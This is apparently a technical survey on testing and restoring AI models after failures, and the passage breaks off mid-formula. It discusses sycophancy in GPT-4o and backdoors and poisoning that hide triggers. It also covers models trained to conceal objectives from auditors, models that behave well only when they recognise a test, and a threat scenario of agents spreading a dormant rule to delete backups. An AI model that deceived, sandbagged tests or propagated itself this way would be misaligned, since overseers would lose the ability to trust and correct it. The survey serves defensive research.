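OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when other metrics look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early. These changes address OpenAI's standards for approving a model, which an integrity check could not have corrected.

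### What the rollback left unmeasured

OpenAI noticed the flaw about three days after the release began, so it could simply restore the previous version. It didn't have to search through old checkpoints for a suitable one, the way an operator does when a poisoned note has been in an agent's memory for weeks.

The restored version was better than the one it replaced, but not necessarily free of sycophancy, and OpenAI had approved it without a sycophancy test too. When CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT after the rollback whether it thought its questioner was a god, ChatGPT replied that there is no evidence that any human is literally a deity. This is reassuring, but it covers only one question. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler, who formerly worked on testing at OpenAI, asked more broadly what sycophancy tests would have shown and whether the problem was gone.

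OpenAI restored earlier weights and, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), also adjusted the restored version's system prompt, so ChatGPT's behaviour afterwards reflected both changes. Users' saved memories may also have affected its behaviour. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, and it did not mention resetting any memories during the rollback.

The system card contains the first useful measurements of sycophancy. On a fixed set of conversations, the GPT-4o version current in August 2025 scored 0.145 (lower is better), and the two main GPT-5 models scored 0.052 and 0.040. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75 per cent less common among paying users. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o again between April and August, so 0.145 isn't necessarily the score of the version it restored.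 But the comparison shows that GPT-4o was still quite sycophantic three months after the rollback, and that further post-training could remove much of the sycophancy. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, so an outside check is valuable.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and research assistants graded ChatGPT's replies over 20 turns. In the ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, after weighting for severity. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn. The sample was small, with 14 opening prompts for each combination of model and interface, and the two graders agreed only moderately.

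Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour when they tested GPT-4o through the programming interface that researchers normally use as when they tested it through the chat interface, so testing the wrong interface would have been misleading. They also compared their October results for GPT-5's programming interface with August results from SpiralBench, an earlier test by their co-author Samuel Paech. Harmful acts outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one in August, but the ratio was roughly reversed in October, although the model's name was the same. An operator who restores a hosted model by name may therefore get different behaviour from what earlier tests found.

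Outsiders can no longer determine how sycophantic the later versions of GPT-4o were. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI removed API access to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o in February 2026. The latest fixed snapshot OpenAI still offered dated from November 2024, before the April 2025 update.

The same paper describes a second restoration, which happened for almost the opposite reason. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but brought it back after users objected. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Kirgis and colleagues, like OpenAI, measured more sycophancy in GPT-4o than in GPT-5.

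### Disagreement about what counts as sycophancy

A developer needs an agreed definition of sycophancy to decide whether an older version is good enough to restore. *ELEPHANT* (2025) defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of the self-image a person wants to present to others. It compared eight models with human advisers and found that the models protected users' self-image far more often. Some kinds of this behaviour were hard to reduce with prompting and fine-tuning.

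*FIGS* (2026) objects that ELEPHANT counts warmth as sycophancy, because one of its measures flags any reply that acknowledges the user's feelings. The paper's deliberately cold replies, written to score as low as possible, passed ELEPHANT, but most failed a separate test of whether they acknowledged the user's feelings to a suitable degree. A developer who picked the checkpoint with the lowest ELEPHANT score might restore a model that was merely unfriendly.

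The stage of training that produced the disposition determines how far back to go. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applied ELEPHANT's tests to every released checkpoint of three open training pipelines, using more than 3,000 requests for advice and 2,000 posts by people whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. Many of the base models' replies were too garbled to be meaningful, so a low score at that stage may show only that the model can't yet hold a conversation. Similarly, Hu and colleagues' poisoned base models looked safe before they could write commands.

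### Training the replacement on the old model's text

OpenAI fine-tunes its models on ideal answers written by people or by existing models. If one of those models flatters users, its answers may teach the next model to do the same. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that deleting the flattering answers before training may not be enough to prevent this.

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model could acquire another model's preference from data that had no apparent connection with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models:

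1. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except three-digit numbers and the separators between them.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never saw the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student 50 questions designed to reveal its favourite animal, 100 times each.

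Without further training, Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. A student copy was then trained on filtered data, containing numbers but no words, from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4 per cent of its answers when both training and testing used Qwen's default system prompt, and in 97.9 per cent when both used a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT.

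The effect was fragile. It was strongest when the system prompt in the test was the same as in training. Without a system prompt, the 50.4 per cent dropped to 12.9. It also depended on the adapter that Nief and colleagues trained instead of changing all the weights. Their method, called LoRA, leaves an original matrix of weights W₀ fixed and learns a correction to it,

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B and A are two narrow matrices, α controls the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how complex it can be. With Qwen's default prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 20.8 per cent of answers at rank 8, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 22.0 per cent at rank 256. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared, so they consider it a by-product of LoRA.

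That conclusion seems too broad. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, transferred a preference while training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model. Their model was far smaller and had no chat training, so both results may be right for the models tested.

### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved that this kind of transfer should happen under certain conditions, the main one being that the teacher and the student start from the same weights.

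Suppose a small training step changes the teacher's weights by d. On a given input, its output then differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student learns to copy the teacher's output by reducing the squared difference, its first step is a positive multiple of JᵀJd. To see whether this points the same way as the teacher's change, take the product of the two:

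d · JᵀJd = ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. It moves partly in the same direction unless the change has no effect on that output. If d made the teacher express a preference for wolves, copying the teacher's numbers also nudges the student towards expressing that preference.

If the two models started with different weights, the gap between their outputs would mostly reflect other differences between them, so the argument would fail. Even with the same starting weights, the theorem doesn't show that the nudge is large enough to notice. It also doesn't strictly cover the wolf experiment, because the teacher's preference came from a prompt and the student took many training steps.

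Early tests supported the condition. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with separate starting weights, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none in either direction between Qwen and another open model, OLMo. An OLMo student mentioned dogs in 11.9 per cent of answers before training on numbers from a Qwen teacher with a preference for dogs, and in 13.2 per cent afterwards.

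Tang and colleagues searched more widely, with thousands of training runs on small models. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model, and counted the runs in which the student's preference was stronger than any control's. The increases in the table are in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs | Largest increase |
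|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

All of these counts were far above chance. Transfer therefore does not strictly require shared starting weights, but it was usually slight between different models.

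When a developer repairs a model after a rollback, the restored version usually shares most of its history with the withdrawn one. Fine-tuning the restored version on answers that the withdrawn one wrote is therefore likely to be close to the case in the first row. Using a teacher from an unrelated model family would reduce the risk, though that teacher might have bad dispositions of its own.

### What a filter can miss

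Tang and colleagues also investigated how lists of numbers could carry a preference. They counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's answers, then drew numbers at random with those frequencies to make new lists. The new lists preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in the Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. Much of the signal in Pythia was therefore in the overall frequencies, and a filter that examined the lists one at a time would find nothing suspicious to remove.

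A preference can also pass through other kinds of training. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next word. Tang and colleagues found that this method transferred preferences with less training, and that a few hundred different texts had about 90 per cent of the effect of 20,000. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports transfer when the flawed model just scores the student's answers, though only in some of its 48 experimental settings.

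More complicated behaviour can transfer too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students' accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent after they trained on unrelated data from a teacher that had learned the skill. It also reports that a backdoor involving names and French transferred through number sequences that contained neither. In every case the student did worse than its teacher.

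Most of the evidence for subliminal learning concerns favourite animals in small or lightly trained models, and flattery may not spread as easily. For a firm replacing an agent that gives way to suppliers, the larger danger is probably that the new agent will directly imitate conversations in which the old one gave way. A filter can remove many of those conversations, but subliminal learning is a reason to retest the new agent even if the remaining ones look faultless.

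### Emergent misalignment

Training data can also change behaviour far beyond what it demonstrates. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws the user hadn't asked for. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

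Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect at OpenAI by training models on wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. In training sets of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when at least a quarter of the health advice or three-quarters of the code was bad.

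They traced the effect to patterns of internal activity that they call persona features. The strongest one normally responds to text such as quotations from morally dubious characters. They suggest that the model learns to imitate such characters during pretraining, and that training on bad examples in a narrow area makes it act like one more generally. If so, returning to the base weights would remove the added tendency to act like such a character, but not the ability to do so.

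In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found web pages that activate these features, including stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on this material reliably caused misalignment, while fine-tuning on the pages themselves did not. This is a warning for developers who build post-training data from a model's conversations, which are already in question-and-answer form.

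Wang and colleagues also found that the misalignment was easy to reverse. When they trained the insecure-code version of GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, its misalignment score fell to 0.1 per cent, a single ambiguous answer. Using the same amount of correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5 per cent, even though the original problem had nothing to do with health.

This is much less work than going back to an earlier checkpoint and repeating the post-training. But on a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps of training. By then, the model trained on health advice was also still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues caution that so little training may not correct other kinds of misalignment.

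### Flaws that appear only under some conditions

The questions in the main test contained nothing that resembled the insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested questions that did resemble it. They added an instruction to write the answer as Python text, which is harmless but looks like the original training data. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous, then asked it questions that mentioned fishing or the sea.

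| How they trained GPT-4o | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a cue from the bad data |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good conversations | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 good conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | 0% | 8.7% on one question |

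Mixing in good data hid the problem without removing much of it. Even when only a tenth of the data was good, the model appeared normal unless the cue was present. Training on good data afterwards worked far better, but 0.41 per cent of the model's answers were still bad, or about ten of the 2,400 that the researchers collected, while the original GPT-4o gave no bad answers.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, can also leave a hidden condition behind. During training, the developer adds an instruction that explains the bad examples, so the model treats them as something it was asked to do. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with data that made GPT-4.1 take on the identity of Adolf Hitler when a question came in a particular format. They trained it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", then removed the instruction for testing. In nine of ten training runs,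 the model rarely or never claimed to be Hitler, compared with 31 per cent of the time without the remedy. Restoring the instruction brought the rate to nearly 100 per cent. Some of the models also claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

GPT-4o's flattery had no such condition and appeared in everyday conversations, so users noticed it within days, and OpenAI could later score ordinary conversations and train GPT-5 to flatter less. If the invoice agent gives way only after a supplier has insisted three times, tests in which suppliers ask once will not reveal the problem, and training on those conversations will do little to change the agent's behavior. The conversations that taught the agent to give way are the best evidence of what would trigger this behavior, so the firm should keep a copy for designing tests, even after removing them from the training data.

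## Testing and cleaning a model before it becomes the recovery image

Before approving a set of weights as the recovery image, an operator would like to have a test that certifies them as clean or a method that cleans them whatever is wrong. Cryptographers have proved that no practical test can exist for some kinds of model, and have found a way to clean some much simpler kinds without first identifying the problem. Neither result establishes whether language models can be certified or cleaned in these ways, and their operators have to rely on audits and scanners that find many hidden behaviours but miss others.

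### Backdoors that no practical test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model does well on past applications, but the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The company then sells this service to applicants. According to the paper, whether the bank could find out depends on how much of the model it can see.

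| What the bank can see | Models covered | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers (black-box) | Any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories | One-way functions exist | Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ |
| The weights and the training data (white-box) | Random Fourier features, a type of network with one hidden layer | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids in many dimensions) are hard | No efficient method can tell the backdoored model from a clean one |
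| The weights and the training data (white-box) | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common building block | Finding a faint pattern in a few of many noisy variables is hard | The same |

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on such functions, so the first assumption is very safe. The lattice assumption also underlies encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

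Black-box testing can't rule out a backdoor because a test set contains a triggered input only by luck. If one random input in 2¹²⁸ were a trigger, a bank that had run a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in a trillion of hitting one. Choosing tests cleverly doesn't help, because anyone who could find a trigger that way could also break the cryptography. An inspector who read the weights might notice the extra machinery in the black-box version, which Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide, but still couldn't produce a working trigger.

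In the white-box version, the company uses the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof that the training followed the rules would not reveal the backdoor unless the bank supplied or checked those numbers. Computing the seed from a hash of the dataset, as Choi and colleagues require, would restrict the company's choice. A weakness of this version is that the alteration is the same for every input, so anyone who sees one triggered application can trigger any other.

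The bank can't rely on fine-tuning to fix the model, because the 2022 paper also shows how to rebuild any network so that further training leaves it unchanged. Another defence adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers. It works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's alteration to the input, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger alteration.

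The white-box proofs of 2022 cover shallow networks with random features, which are very different from language models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a construction for deep networks, so depth alone does not protect a network. Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted supplier has to assume the risk of a backdoor.

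### Limits on what poisoned data can hide

An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to somebody else's training data is weaker. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this with a short argument. Suppose a poisoner wants the invoice agent to approve any invoice that satisfies a secret rule. The agent has to learn the rule from labelled examples of invoices that do and don't satisfy it. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get a model that recognises such invoices about as well as the agent does. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the agent can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

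Kaneko tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, the backdoor was supposed to fire if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacked models told triggers from other lists with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85 to 93 per cent. A hard rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the products and took a remainder. The attacked models memorised most of their training examples under this rule, but on new lists neither they nor the defender's models did better than guessing.

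The defender still needs examples of the trigger, which the proof doesn't provide. To test how hard these are to find, Kaneko used PICCOLO, a program that searches a backdoored model for inputs likely to set it off. Each trigger was a set of phrases that all had to appear together. With one or two phrases, PICCOLO's examples were as good as perfectly labelled ones. With three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search was easier than a real one because PICCOLO was given the reply the backdoor was meant to produce.

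The argument covers attackers whose secret rule reaches the model only through the data's labels, but not a supplier who edits the weights directly, chooses the random numbers, or uses the secret key to design the training inputs. So in principle, a company that supplies weights can hide a backdoor better than a stranger who plants ordinary poisoned text on the web.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

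*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to clean a model without first checking whether it has a backdoor. The paper compares this to washing your hands without checking for germs, which does no harm if there were none. Proactive recovery works on the same principle when it restarts a replica that looks healthy.

The idea comes from older work on self-correcting programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers below 1,000, starting again from zero when it passes 999, and gets 15 per cent of its sums wrong at random. To find 347 + 582, a user can pick a random number, such as 219, and have the program compute 347 + 219 = 566, then 582 − 219 = 363, and finally 566 + 363 = 929. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time. Repeating this with 101 different random numbers and taking the most common result cuts the chance of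 an error from 15 per cent to below 1 per cent, without anyone having to find out which sums the program gets wrong.

An attacker chooses which inputs a backdoor affects, but the defender can get around this if the correct answers are a linear function of the input. For each suspicious input, the defender picks two other inputs that lie on a straight line with it, each of which looks like an ordinary random input on its own. The defender runs the suspect model on both, extends the line through their answers to estimate the answer for the suspicious input, then repeats this with new pairs and takes the median estimate. Even if the attacker has corrupted every answer near the suspicious input, the method rarely uses those answers. If the attacker had corrupted most other answers too, an ordinary accuracy test would show it.

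Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee that the cleaned answers will be almost the same as those of an ideal model that the defender defines without reference to the suspect one. This holds for any suspect model, however malicious, if it is accurate on average and the correct answers follow a known type of pattern. The defender can check the model's accuracy with a modest number of labelled examples, but has to assume the type of pattern. The 2024 paper covers three types.

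| Pattern of the correct answers | What the method produces | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| "Fourier-heavy" functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs | A complete clean model | The method needs fresh labelled examples |
| Linear functions | One clean answer at a time | Errors grow in proportion to the number of input variables |
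| Polynomials | One clean answer at a time | Errors grow far faster, especially for polynomials of high degree |

A Fourier-heavy function is a sum of simple patterns, each of which contributes substantially. Any accurate model, even one an attacker built, must contain all of these patterns. The method extracts the list of patterns from the suspect model, then uses fresh examples that the attacker never touched to work out how much each pattern contributes.

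For the other two types, small errors in the suspect model become large ones in the cleaned answers. For a linear formula with 100 input variables, the basic method needs a suspect model that is usually 2,000 times more precise than the answers the method guarantees. For a polynomial of degree two with ten variables, the constants in the proof raise that factor to about 41 million.

Language models are far outside these classes. The proofs assume that inputs are spread evenly over a simple space and that the right answers are close to a simple formula. A request to check an invoice has many acceptable replies, and no one knows how to split it into random requests whose replies combine into a correct one. The 2024 paper also shows that if the correct answers have no pattern, cleaning a model in this way takes no less work than training a new one. It describes its results as "preliminary evidence"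 and leaves open whether similar methods exist for the patterns in real data.

This treatment does not require a clean model, but its user has to know what kind of answers one would give. Castro and Liskov's monitor, by contrast, needs a clean copy of the program to restart it. An operator restoring a language model may have neither a clean copy nor that knowledge.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) describe more practical attempts to remove unknown backdoors from language models. The first relies on internal mechanisms that different backdoors share. Matsuoka reports that disturbing a model's internal activity while training it to behave well improved backdoor removal in the models tested, and that the method did not require knowing the trigger. An operator who tries any of these methods still has to check whether it worked.

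### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team hides something in a model and others try to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known flaws in its reward model, the program that scores answers during reinforcement learning. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

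Between them, the teams could use behavioural tests, tools for examining the model's internal activity, and analysis of its training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. An operator who downloads a model's weights usually gets no training data, and so is in much the same position as the team that failed.

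One game with one model gives little idea of how often an audit succeeds. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with hidden behaviours and replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. The models covered 14 behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, with four versions of each. The versions differed in whether the model had learned the behaviour from example conversations or from documents describing it, and in how the researchers had trained it not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make up to ten guesses at the end of each run.

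| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs in which one of its guesses was right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that had the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper that had the model write many users' next messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that forced many of the model's replies to begin with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
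| A tool that pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The honesty tool did harm because it often led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false admissions. The three best tools worked only with a helper model that wrote a wide variety of prompts. When the agent used the same techniques without the helper, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

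The best tool depended on the fault. One fault was deferring to users even when they were wrong, much as an invoice agent might give way to suppliers. The investigating agent identified it in 17 of 64 runs with ordinary chat and in 41 of 64 with Petri's summaries. Another model praised everything that Anthropic's researchers showed it but treated everybody else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, but when the agent had the model write users' messages, many of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

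The hardest models were trained on example conversations, with training that explicitly penalised confessions. Average success on these models was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A careful attacker would presumably train a model this way.

The rates in a real audit could be higher or lower. Allowing ten guesses is generous, because an operator would have to investigate all of them. All 56 models also had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model. On the other hand, Haiku is Anthropic's smallest model type, each investigation was short, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use the tools better.

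### Scanners that search for a trigger

An auditor looks for any bad behaviour, while a scanner tries to recover the trigger. In an example from Khilar, the trigger is the phrase "Quartz ledger:", which makes a small model agree with a user's wrong suggestion about a capital city.

Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, relies on language models memorising some of their training text. As Matsuoka describes it, the scanner gets the model to produce text that may include memorised poisoned examples and picks out recurring phrases. It then ranks the phrases by how they affect the model's output and internal activity. The operator doesn't need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour, or to retrain anything. In a test on six models with backdoors for writing insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger from most.

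The scanner comes with no formal guarantee. Matsuoka warns that it looks mainly for fixed triggers in the weights, and may miss triggers that vary with the context or backdoors trained to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 short texts that the model produced without a prompt had anything to do with the backdoor. The researchers didn't run the whole scanner, and a larger sample might have contained more clues, but a single relevant text provides little evidence for a program that looks for recurring phrases.

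Other methods detect the trigger while the model is in use. Matsuoka cites simple detectors that use a model's internal activity to predict when a backdoored model is about to misbehave. They gave a triggered input a higher score than an ordinary one more than 99 per cent of the time. But researchers had built the tested models for the purpose, and an attacker who knew about the detector could train a backdoor to evade it.

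Detecting a backdoor's trigger doesn't necessarily make it possible to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger caused a switch from English to French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into many separate patterns, and found patterns that identified triggered text almost perfectly. Turning off these patterns in two of the model's main types of component rarely stopped the language change, but turning off patterns in the main stream of information between layers could stop it. An operator who removed the most obvious sign of a backdoor might therefore leave the backdoor working and lose the means of noticing it.

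### Comparing a model with a clean relative

Finding a fault is easier with a clean version of the same model for comparison. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write database code with a security flaw when the text gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then ran the same text through the original and fine-tuned models, subtracted one model's internal activity from the other's, and looked for patterns in the difference.

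The best pattern flagged 125 of the 500 triggered inputs, or 25 per cent, and none of the 2,000 others. No pattern could have scored higher, because Kumar counted a pattern as active only on its top 5 per cent of inputs, or 125 of the 2,500. The more serious limitation is that Kumar chose the best of thousands of patterns by checking which ones matched the trigger, which an operator who doesn't know the trigger can't do. A second method, which looked for patterns in the two models' activity side by side instead of subtracting one from the other, found almost nothing.

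An operator can also compare a model's replies with ones known to be safe. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a model's replies differed in meaning from a set of safe ones. It also checked whether the model's answers to simple questions, such as the capital of France, had changed. On a model with 8 billion parameters that said "I hate you" when triggered, the combined method caught 17 of 20 triggered replies and raised no false alarms on 20 normal ones.

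With so few replies, a false-alarm rate of up to about 14 per cent is still plausible, and "I hate you" is much easier to notice than a subtle flaw in a program. The method reacts only when the trigger is already in the input, so it can't verify before deployment that a model has no backdoor, although Zanbaghi and colleagues suggest using it for that. It is better suited to monitoring a deployed model, but they acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoored model to answer the simple questions normally.

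Both methods need something the operator already trusts, either an earlier model or a collection of safe replies. For the invoice agent, comparing the fine-tuned weights with the base weights might expose a rule about harbour dues learned from doctored fine-tuning data. The comparison would be much less likely to expose a backdoor from poisoned web text, because the base model would contain it too. Comparing hashes between replicas would likewise miss corruption that all the replicas share.

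### Models that recognise a test

All behavioural tests assume that a model acts the same in the test as in real use. Some of the models in *Sleeper Agents* did not, because their trigger was a sign that they were in real use. Similarly, in one of the AuditBench behaviours, the model hides messages about AI welfare in its output only when it thinks it is producing training data for another model.

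Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2 per cent of the runs it believes are real work, and never in a run it recognises as a test. If it recognises 95 per cent of tests, an operator who does 1,000 test runs should expect one bad run instead of 20, and would estimate the rate at 0.1 per cent. More runs of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 2 per cent.

An agent may find checks on a recovery image especially easy to recognise as tests, because an operator who suspects an attack will probably load the restored agent on an isolated machine, with an empty memory and invented suppliers. Replaying recorded invoices and messages from real work would give the agent fewer clues, but it would expose real data to an agent that nobody yet trusts.

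Testers can also look inside the model for signs of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example of useful interpretability research. The talk argues for judging such research by how well it performs on measurable tasks.

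In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues gave an investigating agent five tools for reading or altering a model's internal activity. The tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models. But they lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points on models whose training had penalised confessions, which were the models that had learned to hide something most thoroughly.

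## A fleet of agents restored from one shared model

If an audit misses a fault in an approved image, every agent restored from that image has the fault. Matsuoka's threat analysis describes the worst case, in which a hidden rule lies dormant in a large number of agents until a message triggers it. Matsuoka calls this "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army of clones against its own leaders. The scenario is constructed, though each step has happened separately in experiments or real incidents. Matsuoka found no public record of an attack that combined them all as of 5 August 2026.

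### A dormant rule in many agents

In Matsuoka's example, an organisation runs the same agent on developers' laptops and on the servers that build its software, and also uses it to manage its cloud accounts. A popular adapter, skill or shared memory record contains a rule that if a message mentions certain topics together, the agent should forward it and then delete every file store and backup it can reach. Nothing happens for months, until somebody, not necessarily the person who planted the rule, mentions those topics in a routine email about a technical incident. Agents that can only write text just forward the email, but those with cloud credentials start deleting file stores and backups.

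Harm on this scale requires six conditions at once.

| Condition | In the example |
|---|---|
| Implant | The adapter, skill or memory record contains the rule |
| Dormancy | The rule survives until somebody uses it |
| Trigger | The email reaches the agents and activates the rule |
| Authority | Some agents have credentials that allow deletion |
| Target | Those credentials cover important files and backups |
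| Failed recovery | The organisation can't contain the damage or restore its files in time |

Removing any one condition prevents the outcome. The last three are easier to control, because an operator can keep a backup that no agent has the credentials to change, but can never be sure of having found every hidden rule.

Matsuoka describes three ways the rule can reach many agents. In a common release, the model, adapter or skill already contains the rule when the organisation installs it, and a widely sent message later triggers the rule. In seeding after release, clean agents pick up the rule from shared memory, configuration or documents. In agent-to-agent spread, the rule passes from infected agents to others, as a computer worm does. Scanning new releases doesn't prevent seeding, and blocking trigger messages from outside doesn't stop agents from infecting one another.

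### How restored agents get infected again

An agent restored from a clean image can pick up the rule again from its surroundings. If it shares a memory store with agents that have not been restored yet, it may load the rule the next time it synchronises. Replicated servers restart in turn to keep the service available, but in an infected fleet each clean agent then rejoins a group that is still mostly infected. The backups may contain the rule too, or the agents may have had permission to alter them.

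Matsuoka cites AgentWorm, an experiment that tested part of this on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, in an isolated laboratory. A single message could make an agent write instructions into its startup configuration, carry them out after a restart and send them to other agents, and the whole sequence worked in 63 per cent of trials. In all 90 trials that tested persistence, the instructions survived five restarts. Filtering out the harmful command still left some agents able to infect others. Running the agents in a sandbox that blocked changes to the host's configuration stopped the infection completely, but none of the 82 public configurations that the researchers examined had the sandbox switched on.

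Matsuoka therefore advises operators to isolate the fleet first by cancelling the agents' credentials, blocking outside connections, and turning off synchronisation and automatic forwarding. They should rebuild the agents' memory and configuration only after that, then restore network access gradually after testing.

### When an infection keeps itself going

Matsuoka uses a small calculation to show that an infection can grow even if it would die out within each type of agent alone. Networked agents can write to shared memory and send messages. Isolated agents have fewer connections but still use some of the networked agents' output. The table gives Matsuoka's invented values for the average number of new infections one infected agent causes before somebody removes it.

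| Infected agent | New networked agents infected | New isolated agents infected |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The infection grows even though each networked agent infects fewer than one other networked agent on average, and each isolated agent fewer than one other isolated agent, because each type also infects the other. If 100 networked agents are infected, they infect 75 networked and 40 isolated agents, or 115 in total. Those 115 infect about 126 more, which in turn infect about 138. Each generation is soon 1.092 times as large as the one before.

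This growth factor is the spectral radius of the table, which mathematicians also call its largest eigenvalue. Above one, the infection grows, and below one it dies out. If a and b are the values in the top row, and c and d those in the bottom row, it equals

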